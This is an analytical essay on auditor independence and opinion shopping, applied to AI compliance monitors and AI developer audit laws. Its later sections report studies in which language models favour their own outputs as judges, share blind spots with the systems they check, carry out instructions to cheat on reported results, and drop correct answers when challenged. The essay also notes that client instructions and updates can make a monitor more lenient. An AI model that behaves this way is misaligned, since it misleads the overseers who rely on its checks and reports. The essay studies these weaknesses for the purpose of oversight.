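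Later research suggests that opinion shopping continued after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on auditors' independence in 2002. According to Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*, a study of more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012 linked shopping to lower audit quality and more reporting failures. The American Accounting Association, whose journal published the study, adds that most of the companies shopped and that their managers benefited. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that clients also succeeded in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in a company's accounts, mainly in places where audit firms competed hard. These opinions are probably the closest thing in auditing to a compliance check. There is a similar pattern among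 advisers on executive pay. In *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion*, a study of large British companies from 2002 to 2008, executives received bigger salary increases in the year their company changed its main pay consultant.

A client can also get a lenient result without any checker lowering its standards. In a 2009 theory of ratings inflation, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assume that every credit rating agency is honest and unbiased but makes errors. If a borrower can collect several ratings and publish the best one, the published ratings are too high on average. The bias is worse for complicated securities, where honest agencies disagree more. A bank that tries out three monitors and buys the one with the fewest alerts does much the same thing. The bank may only want to save on reviewers, but it will tend to choose the vendor that errs most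 towards leniency. Penalizing lenient vendors would not stop this, because none of the three has done anything wrong.

### The case for letting firms leave

Some firms leave a checker because it is bad at its job. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, examined companies that moved from one office of their audit firm to another. Those that obtained a better opinion tended to choose offices that raised fewer false alarms about companies' survival, and they later reported higher-quality earnings than companies that switched without getting a better opinion. They conclude that these switches were mostly attempts to get a more accurate opinion, and that they improved audits. A bank whose monitor flags thousands of harmless messages has the same legitimate reason to leave, and a rule that prevented it from switching would waste its reviewers'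 time on false alarms.

Competition also lowers prices, at least for a while. The UK's Competition Commission found that the median company's audit fee fell 17% in the first year after a switch, but that fees had returned to their old level by the third year, International Accounting Bulletin reported. A vendor may well offer a similar discount to win a bank and recover it once the bank is locked in. In Sweden, ending the car inspection monopoly made inspectors more lenient, but Habte found that competition also led stations to open for longer, and estimated that shorter journeys were worth about 100 kronor to the average car owner.

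Firms that can leave often stay anyway. In the Competition Commission's *Evidence on switching costs (and implications for barriers to entry)*, executives and directors said that choosing a new auditor was fairly manageable and that the real burden was the months spent teaching it the business. One audit committee chair, a former audit partner, called first-year audits "scary" because the auditors know so little about the company. The Commission also listed the risk that a new auditor would take a less favourable view of the accounts. A company that fears this is content with its current auditor's view, so its long loyalty doesn't show how strict the auditor is.

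Auditors can feel pressure to please managers even when companies rarely switch, because they know managers could replace them. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the Commission provisionally found that companies were reluctant to change auditors, but that auditors still often focused on the needs of senior managers, who had the main say in whether to keep them.

### Rules for changing vendors

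Rules on switching have to make it harder to leave a vendor for being strict without trapping firms with vendors that are simply bad.

A fixed term reduces the threat of switching if it binds the party that wants leniency. Chile's ten-year concessions protected stations from the government, but drivers could still go elsewhere, and the stations became lenient. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant set a maximum but guaranteed the auditor no minimum. An AI monitor would need a minimum term, perhaps four years, during which the bank could end the contract only for listed failures such as outages, data leaks or poor accuracy in an outside test. In the invented example, this would mostly remove the $400,000 incentive to be lenient until renewal came near. A single term without renewal would remove it from the last year too, but the vendor would lose its main reward for good service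 and might still hope to sell the bank other products.

Forcing firms to switch vendors often has drawbacks. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, warned that mandatory switching could become a "sham process" and that smaller audit firms could not afford to bid so often, PYMNTS reported. It suggested an interval of ten years instead. Fixed terms also don't stop a bank from initially choosing the vendor with the fewest alerts.

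Notifying the regulator would make switches between vendors more visible. American listed companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor, along with any disagreements and any unfavourable opinions in the previous two years. When Lennox wrote, professional rules also made the departing auditor notify the securities regulator separately, so officials could identify companies that had not disclosed a change. The 17% of dismissals that Lennox attributes to opinion shopping happened under these rules, so notice does not stop the practice, but it does make it more expensive. Lennox cites a 1982 study in which share prices fell when companies disclosed a change that involved a disagreement.

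A notice about a change of monitor would go to a supervisor instead of investors, and the stated reasons would probably be bland. A bank is unlikely to write that its old monitor found too much, and a vendor looking for new clients has little to gain by accusing a former client. Facts about the change would be more useful. If the notice had to include monthly alert counts, past disputes over thresholds and the result of every trial with a rival vendor, the regulator could see whether the bank switched just after a jump in alerts or chose the most lenient of the vendors it tried.

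Running the old and new monitors side by side for a few months would show the regulator what the old checker would have found, which Lennox had to estimate. It would also make it easier to compare their strictness when breaches are rare. The invented bank has 1,000,000 messages and 1,000 breaches a month. Suppose the old monitor flags 20,000 messages, including 800 breaches, and the new one flags 5,000 of those same messages, including 600 breaches. The 15,000 messages that only the old monitor flags then contain 200 breaches, or one in 75, so a reviewer who read a random 1,500 of them would expect to find about 20. Finding that many would show that the new monitor is more lenient, while finding almost none would show that it mostly removes false alarms.

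The comparison does not reveal the 200 breaches that both monitors miss. A bank could also manipulate it by loosening the old monitor beforehand, or by running the new one strictly during the trial and relaxing it later. The regulator would therefore need the settings of both monitors from some months before the trial until well after it. Someone other than the bank's staff should read the sample. The bank would also have to pay for two systems at once, which is reasonable for a large bank but probably too expensive for a small one. A small bank could instead run both monitors on one month of stored messages.

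A new vendor that receives the old records does not have to take the bank's word for what happened before. The Competition Commission describes an auditor that took over the audit of more parts of a company's business shortly before the end of the financial year. The auditor found that nobody had fully reconciled certain balances in the UK accounts. It accepted management's assurances for that year, partly because the previous auditor had been satisfied, and asked for a full reconciliation the next year. A new monitoring vendor that received no history would be in a similar position. To avoid this, it would need the old alerts and the decisions on them, any alerts still waiting for review, the list of exemptions and the stored messages.

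A complete handover in a standard format also makes it easier for a bank to leave its vendor. This helps banks with poor vendors, but it puts more pressure on strict vendors to relax their checks. If a regulator required the handover but no minimum term or parallel run, it could end up making monitors more lenient.

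## How laws define an independent auditor

A minimum contract term would protect a strict checker only from being dropped by its client. Laws that require an outside audit have to address other ties between the two sides as well, and most do so by listing the forbidden ones, such as owning shares in the client or taking a fee that depends on the result. The audited firm normally still picks the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to rehire the same people the next year.

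### Illinois and the AI developers

The newest list comes from Illinois, whose governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make AI developers hire an outside auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York only make large developers describe how they use third parties. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads this as requiring a statement of the developer's own policy, not an audit.

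From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's main section. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of such models. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

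The Act leaves out several restrictions that are common elsewhere. An auditor may sell the developer other services and audit the same developer for any number of years, and its staff may go to work for the developer the day after signing the audit report. No public body approves the auditor, and the developer can drop it after a bad report without telling anyone why. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Since it expressly lets the developer pay the auditor, ordinary fees presumably don't count as one, and an auditor could earn nearly all its income from one developer.

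The developer also writes much of what the auditor checks. The Act requires it to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which it would treat a model as capable of causing a catastrophe. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, which depends largely on whether it followed its own framework. Even an auditor with no ties to the developer might therefore find that the developer complied, although it had set its thresholds too high.

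The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises.

The state gets much less. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, and the Act gives them no routine right to the full one. The developer makes the redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must explain them as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy held by officials from public-records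 requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to receive some, perhaps voluntarily from developers or through a lawsuit.

A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Even for the smallest developer the Act covers, $1 million is under 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

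### Europe's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. Article 37 makes platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for an independent audit every year. Like Illinois, the EU forbids fees that depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise to sell none for 12 months afterwards. No auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

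Platforms must send the complete report to the European Commission and their national regulator, and may remove confidential material only from the public copy. This is probably the most useful difference from Illinois, because officials see embarrassing findings even if a platform hides them from the public.

The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, and many services received an overall opinion of "negative". These results contrast with the lenient audits in Gujarat and are evidence against the view that a paying client always gets the verdict it wants. But under the Commission's detailed rules, failing to meet a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A negative opinion does a platform little harm when many of its competitors received one too, so its auditor has little reason to avoid giving it.

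The same rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. If the law requires a "timely" decision on a complaint, the auditor starts from the platform's definition of "timely". Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where an outside opinion would have been most useful. The first round of audits therefore showed that auditors paid by the platforms will report failures, but gave less evidence of whether they would do so on the questions that matter most to the platforms.

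### New York City's hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers who let a program make or substantially assist with hiring or promotion decisions must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a program picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

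The city's rules disqualify an auditor who has helped to use, develop or distribute the program. They also disqualify one who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. These rules prevent self-review, a conflict of interest in which a checker judges work it helped to produce. A vendor may commission and pay for an audit of its own product but can't carry it out.

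In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The employer decides whether its program influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it isn't covered.

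In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. This suggests that a careful definition of independence does little good when the firm decides whether to be audited and nobody checks that decision closely.

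### Company accounts after Enron

American rules on financial auditors are older and much more detailed. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore barred auditors of listed companies from also selling those companies bookkeeping, financial information systems, internal audit and several other services.

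The Act also moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors on the audit committee, who appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The partner who leads the audit must hand over to another partner after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

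Congress also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Its inspectors reopen a selection of finished audits. In 46% of those they reviewed in 2023, they found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but without inspections nobody would have a figure. Illinois and New York City have no body that does this for their audits. The American rules don't remove every pressure on auditors, since companies still pay them, and the research on opinion shopping found that it continued after 2002.

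| | Illinois SB 315 | EU platform audits | New York City hiring tools | US listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Developer | Platform | Employer or vendor | Independent directors |
| May pay depend on the result? | No | No | No explicit rule | No |
| Other paid work | No limit | None on related matters for 12 months before and after | None on the audited program | Many kinds forbidden; directors must approve the rest |
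| Longest service | No limit | Ten years | No limit | Five years for the lead partner, no limit for the firm |
| What the auditor checks against | Mostly the developer's own framework | The law, starting from the platform's benchmarks | A formula set by the city | Public accounting standards |
| What officials can see | Redacted report | Complete report | Published summary | Full opinion, and working papers on inspection |

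### What reformers want for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for audits of AI developers, would add many of the restrictions missing from the Illinois law. It argues that banning fees tied to results is not enough, because an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment methods that avoid direct dependence on the audited company. The Illinois law, which came six months after the paper, kept the usual arrangement in which the company pays its auditor.

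Brundage and colleagues say auditors should avoid relying on any one client for a material share of their income. In other industries the benchmark is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. They set no figure for AI because there are so few leading developers. An audit firm with equal-sized clients and no other work would need seven of them to get below 15% and 11 to get below 10%, and there may not be enough leading developers for that. They suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other clients.

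The shortage of experts creates a similar problem with staff, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the developers or own shares in them. The paper recommends that lead auditors be forbidden to hold direct equity in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. If a long one would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow part of the audit. Lead auditors should probably also sign their findings, which the paper says has improved results in financial auditing.

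Brundage and colleagues also draw on AEF-1, which they describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and lets them choose their methods. Standard contract terms like these would make opinion shopping harder, since a developer could no longer look for the auditor that accepts the weakest terms. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the work better than most but would also benefit from a larger market for it.

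### METR inside Anthropic

An auditor can meet every financial test and still depend on the company for what it sees and what it may publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has spent more time inside the AI developer Anthropic than most outside auditors would. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and defined independence as holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally.

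METR took no payment for its next assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

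METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but only the two parties can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

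METR did negotiate one important protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under those terms and records that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

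METR has also criticized Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report made METR's criticism more specific. The public version put the speed-up in Anthropic's research at "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

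Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, thinks none of this amounts to a real check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the new arrangement began, Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants because of their social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. METR's published criticisms count against the stronger claim that it can't act independently, but Anthropic can still revoke its authority. METR also discloses on its website that it does research on the same companies' models with access and tokens they provide, so it would lose more than one assessment if a company shut it out.

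An auditor therefore depends on a firm that controls its access, even when the firm doesn't pay it. Brundage and colleagues would copy a partial remedy from financial auditing, where an auditor whose client withholds evidence without good reason should treat the gap as a bad sign and reflect it in the opinion. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the information it reviewed, but not what the developer withheld.

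### Where this leaves a monitor bought as software

A bank that buys an AI compliance monitor hasn't hired an auditor under any of these laws. SB 315 calls for a list of personnel and a lead auditor's signature, so a program can't be the auditor, though an auditor may use one. The EU's rules apply to auditing organisations, New York City's to a person or group, and Sarbanes-Oxley's to accounting firms. Suppose the bank owned a tenth of its vendor, bought consulting from it and paid it a bonus whenever false alerts fell. None of the four laws would forbid this, even though the bank's staff decide which alerts count as false. Bank examiners might well object, since they expect someone independent to validate the system, but that expectation applies to whoever tests the monitor, not to the vendor's ties to the bank.

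The laws treat some monitors as things to be audited. An Illinois auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls, which would include a monitor the developer uses to police its own models. Sarbanes-Oxley would probably stop an accounting firm from selling a company it audits a monitor that does the work of the company's internal audit department, because the firm would then be reviewing its own product. Local Law 144 applies the same principle directly to software, but only to programs used in hiring and promotion.

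Legislators could fairly easily extend the bans on shared ownership and result-based pay to vendors, whether or not they also chose to approve the monitors themselves. Neither ban would affect the bank's control over which messages the monitor receives. To address that, the vendor would need at least the right to tell outsiders when the client has withheld something important, which METR obtained.

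## Whether software escapes the human auditor's conflict of interest

Lawmakers wrote these rules for people and firms because only people and firms own shares, collect fees and worry about their next contract. A vendor can use this as a selling point, arguing that if the prospect of gain biases auditors, a program that gains nothing should have no conflict of interest.

### The argument from neutrality

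In steps, the argument is:

1. Auditors favour their clients because they want the next fee or the next promotion.
2. A program receives no fee and has no career.
3. Therefore a program does not favour the client, and its verdicts are neutral.

Software escapes part of the human auditor's conflict of interest. In the CDO ratings that Griffin and Tang studied, the generosity came from the agency's adjustments, not its model. An automatic sensor in a Gujarat chimney would have had no incentive to report readings just under 150 milligrams.

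An AI monitor with no interests of its own still isn't independent if its findings depend on what the client wants. A shopkeeper's scale has no interest in the price of apples, but the shopkeeper can set it to read heavy. Similarly, in Skreta and Veldkamp's theory, even honest rating agencies produce inflated ratings.

Unlike the program, the vendor has a fee to protect, and it makes most of the decisions that shape the findings. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe such decisions in unusual detail in *ComplianceNLP*. They developed a monitor that a financial institution ran for four months alongside its manual process. The monitor reads new regulations, compares them with the institution's internal policies and flags gaps, meaning duties the policies do not cover.

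To train the program, three compliance experts labelled 8,742 sentences from regulations, marking among other things whether each one imposes a duty, forbids something or only recommends it. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Of the errors that the developers examined by hand, 19% involved hedged wording. A vendor has to decide how its program should read such wording, and its customers are banks, though nothing in the study suggests that these developers chose the lenient reading. The vendor also sets the default threshold, which a client may never change.

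Clients can influence a monitor more directly through updates. At the institution in the study, the developers log every case in which an analyst disagrees with the monitor and use the log to improve it. They also adjusted one component on only 50 examples from a second bank, and the monitor's score for finding gaps there rose from 84.1 to 86.3 out of 100. Examples from a compliance department that wanted fewer gaps reported could presumably make the monitor find fewer.

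The complaints a vendor hears can affect how strict its monitor stays. Guo and colleagues found that a single missed gap badly damaged the analysts' trust, so they set the monitor to catch more, even though this produced more false alerts. This is good evidence that some clients want strictness. However, the analysts knew about the misses only because the manual process was still running and caught 47 of them. Once a firm stops checking by hand, most of its staff's complaints will be about false alerts. A vendor that responds to each complaint in good faith could then loosen the monitor a little with every update.

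### The Delve affair

Some vendors both help a firm comply and help produce the evidence that it has complied. This creates a risk of self-review, the conflict that New York City's hiring rules are meant to prevent. The best-known recent dispute about it concerns Delve, a compliance software start-up. Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

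Most of the dispute is about SOC 2 reports, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's safeguards for customer data are sound. A "Type II" report also covers whether the safeguards worked over a period of months. The law does not require these reports, but many large companies will not buy software from a supplier that lacks one. Delve promised to use AI to get its clients ready in days.

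In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused the company Delve of faking compliance (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The client and the company disagree on fewer points than the headlines suggested.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What neither side disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and verdicts in advance | Independent auditors test the safeguards and issue the final reports | Delve supplies a draft report |
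| Delve gave clients fabricated evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | These are templates, which clients must review and edit | Delve supplies the templates |
| Delve steered clients to audit firms that signed without checking | Clients may choose any auditor, and the firms in Delve's network are accredited | Delve runs a network of auditors |

DeepDelver alleged that Delve marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it does not produce fake evidence.

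DeepDelver's main evidence is a set of files that Delve left open to the public in late 2025. Kaushik told clients at the time that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports, and called the accusations of fraud false. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same stock sentence about security software in 493 of them. The count shows only that the reports share that sentence, though accounts of the affair sometimes describe 493 nearly identical reports. Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud because, as Delve points out, many companies adopt the same standard safeguards and describe them in the same words.

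All 259 Type II reports contained the same conclusions for four safeguards, down to a missing word. According to each report, nobody could test the safeguards because the client had not suffered a security incident, made a significant change among its key staff or lost a customer. If 95% of start-ups go three months without a significant change among key staff, which seems generous, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million. Somebody evidently wrote those conclusions without looking at each client.

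The files were drafts, which can contain placeholder text, so they don't show whether an auditor corrected them before signing. If the auditors did their own tests and rewrote the conclusions, Delve's fault was a bad template. If they signed the text unchanged, the reports were worthless as independent opinions. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed it unchanged, which Delve denies.

Even the undisputed facts show a risk of self-review. The vendor supplies the policies, collects the evidence that the client follows them, drafts the report on that evidence and introduces the auditor. An auditor who disagrees with the finished draft has to do extra work and may lose future referrals.

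DeepDelver's account also bears on the neutrality argument because, if it is true, neither of Delve's two AI tools favoured anyone, but people ignored correct answers from one and gave the other false material to work from. According to the account, when the client asked Delve's AI assistant about the evidence on the platform, it answered more than half the time that the evidence was insufficient, yet the client passed its audit. The other tool reportedly answered about 70% of a large customer's security questionnaire, but many of the answers were false because it drew on policies that the client had adopted knowing they were inaccurate. Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, cites the same 70% as proof that the product's AI works.

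The client was partly responsible too. DeepDelver describes bargaining Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour security test included, and then keeping quiet about the false answers in the hope of winning deals. As in Gujarat, the price was far below the cost of proper work, a warning the buyer could see. The large customers in those deals needed an honest report but had no part in choosing the vendor or the auditor.

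### What has happened since

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Kaushik conceded that Delve had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company stopped all automation touching auditors' work and removed some audit firms from its network. It also offered every client a free new audit, though Delve would again introduce the auditor. Kaushik maintains that an attacker bought the product under false pretences, stole internal data and used it for a smear campaign. An attacker's motives would matter for DeepDelver's credibility but would not change the text of the leaked drafts.

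In one lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI, the plaintiff also sued Delve because another defendant had obtained its compliance certification through Delve. The complaint relies on the whistleblower's account, which is still an allegation.

The accounting profession has gone further, although its guidance does not name Delve. It was already worried in February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's post, when Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quoted an auditor who said that any five reports from some of these sources would be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". By then there were dozens of vendors, and they had built networks of mostly small accounting firms to sign the reports.

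In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* listed ways a vendor can compromise an auditor who has no financial tie to the audited company. An auditor may get most of its clients from one vendor or accept a vendor's deadline. The vendor may set the audit fee as part of a package, charge the auditor for access to evidence, or forbid the auditor to disparage it. Illinois's ban on financial interests between developer and auditor would not cover any of these, because the pressure comes from a third company.

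Accountants in the US review one another's firms, and the AICPA, their professional body, has changed how these reviews deal with SOC 2. A reviewer who sees warning signs should now compare several reports, often about five, from different partners at the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards, and the firm may have to pay an outsider to check its finished reports. From 1 June the AICPA's staff also planned to contact reviewers before they started, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Comparing reports in this way is DeepDelver's method on a small scale, and it should catch the crudest templates. But the reviews cover accounting firms, not vendors, and a vendor could defeat the comparison by having a language model reword each report.

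In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, a certified accountant who had not verified the allegations, sees a gap in enforcement. The AICPA oversees accreditation, state boards license individual accountants and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) steps in when public companies are involved, so it is unclear who checks reports on private companies. Oliver also recalls BF Borgers, an audit firm that the SEC charged with fabricating documentation on a huge scale, so mass-producing audits does not require AI. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends that companies relying on such reports get written confirmation that the auditors designed and ran their own tests, and ask the vendor what the auditor sees and when.

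### When a language model is the judge

Self-review can also happen inside the software. Suppose the hypothetical bank from the earlier sections uses a chatbot to answer customers and buys a monitor to screen the answers. If both run on the same language model, the model is checking its own output, even if the bank bought them from different vendors.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 rated their own text above text that human readers considered equally good, and that training models to recognize their own writing better strengthened this preference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) measured how far pairs of models make the same mistakes and found that a model acting as judge also gives higher scores to other models whose mistakes resemble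 its own.

This bias does not depend on a fee or career, so the argument from neutrality does not rule it out. However, the experiments mostly concern the quality of answers, while a monitor usually checks something narrower, such as whether a message promises a return. That leaves less room for subjective judgment, so the bias is probably smaller in compliance work.

Shared errors are likely to be the larger problem. If a model does not recognize "you can count on 6%" as a promise, the chatbot may write it and the monitor may pass it. Using two different models does not remove the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question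 with four options, models that guessed at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. A bank that buys the best chatbot and the best monitor may therefore get two products that make many of the same mistakes.

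Shared errors also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. Guo and colleagues' monitor flagged 1,127 gaps that analysts confirmed and missed 47 that the manual process found, so they estimate that it caught 1,127 of 1,174, or 96%. They calculate that if the manual process found only 90% of gaps, the monitor would have missed about 52 and still caught 95.6%. But this assumes that people find the gaps the monitor misses as often as they find any others. If people found only a quarter of those gaps, the monitor would have missed 188 and caught about 86%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two may share blind spots. They report only a weak link between the monitor's confidence and how hard a gap was to find by hand, but they measured it on the 47 gaps found by hand, which excludes every gap that both missed.

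Language models also tend to do what the person instructing them wants. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to have die rolls reported on their behalf, with more money for higher numbers. Some instructed another person and some instructed a language model. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Adding ethical rules reduced the cheating but usually did not end it, and a specific ban on the dishonest act worked best.

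The task is a simple version of an auditor's job, since the agent sees a fact and reports it to someone who pays according to the report. The result reverses part of the neutrality argument, because a program with no career also has no licence to lose and no reputation among colleagues to protect. If a sales director asks a compliance officer to ignore certain messages, the officer can refuse, resign or call the regulator, but a monitor may simply comply if the same request is written into its instructions.

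An AI monitor can also change its finding after someone objects to it. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three leading models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in 58% of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases a right answer became wrong. The AI checker that Tao and colleagues tested also reclassified a system after its user objected. A monitor that lets staff dispute its findings should therefore keep both the original and the revised finding.

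These studies tested outdated models, and newer ones may resist lenient instructions better. But a monitor also needs to follow instructions to be useful. A model that does so reliably will follow strict instructions as well as lenient ones, so the monitor's strictness depends on who writes them.

### The people who check the alerts

Most firms that use monitors keep people in charge of the final decision, partly as a safeguard against bad software. The safeguard is weaker if the reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. Guo and colleagues saw this in their trial, where 34% of analysts at first accepted the monitor's outputs without independently verifying them. The share fell to 12% after the developers introduced weekly calibration exercises and displayed the monitor's confidence in each finding.

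The improvement is encouraging, but the numbers are rough. Guo and colleagues do not say how many analysts there were. Their separate user study had 12, and no whole number of people out of 12 makes 34%, so the percentages must refer to another group. The study of the analysts also had no comparison group, so they might have become more careful without the exercises.

In the same trial, however, analysts re-verified 78% of the monitor's outputs in the first month and only 23% by the fourth, mostly the severe ones. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign that the monitor had earned the analysts' trust. It may have, since the share of flagged gaps that analysts confirmed rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. But that figure comes from the same analysts who were checking less, and a finding they confirm without checking still counts as correct, so the measured accuracy can rise even if the monitor stays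 the same.

Firms also have a financial reason to let human review decline. With people still reviewing every output, the monitor cost $48,200 a month, compared with $45,000 for the manual process. The developers project savings of 26% and later 55% from giving the monitor more autonomy over minor findings, which would remove much of the human review.

Automation bias can work against the firm, because a reviewer who accepts every result also accepts false alerts. But it probably favours the firm overall, since somebody has to look at a flagged message and the salesperson who wrote it may protest, while nobody opens a message the monitor passes. Trust in the software therefore does the most harm among these unopened messages.

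### What software does better

Testers can check a compliance monitor with planted cases, which are records they have written so that the right verdict is known in advance. Like an inspector who checks a shop's scale with a known weight, they do not need to ask about the motives of the firm being checked.

Suppose a tester writes 400 messages that break the rules at the invented bank and runs them through the monitor, which flags 320. The monitor's catch rate on such messages is 80%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Random back-checks are laborious because breaches are rare, but with planted cases the tester decides how many there are. The tester can also measure false alerts by writing 400 lawful messages that closely resemble the unlawful ones, for instance by changing "will return 6%" to "returned 6% last year".

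Testers can also use planted cases to look for favouritism. A tester can send the same message twice, once under the name of the bank's best salesperson and once under a junior's, and any consistent difference in the verdicts is unfair treatment. To check whether a vendor is more lenient with an important client, a tester could run one set of messages through the monitor as the vendor has configured it for each of two banks. Comparing the results could take an afternoon, whereas Duflo and colleagues needed a two-year experiment to show that Gujarat's audit firms treated industrial plants differently.

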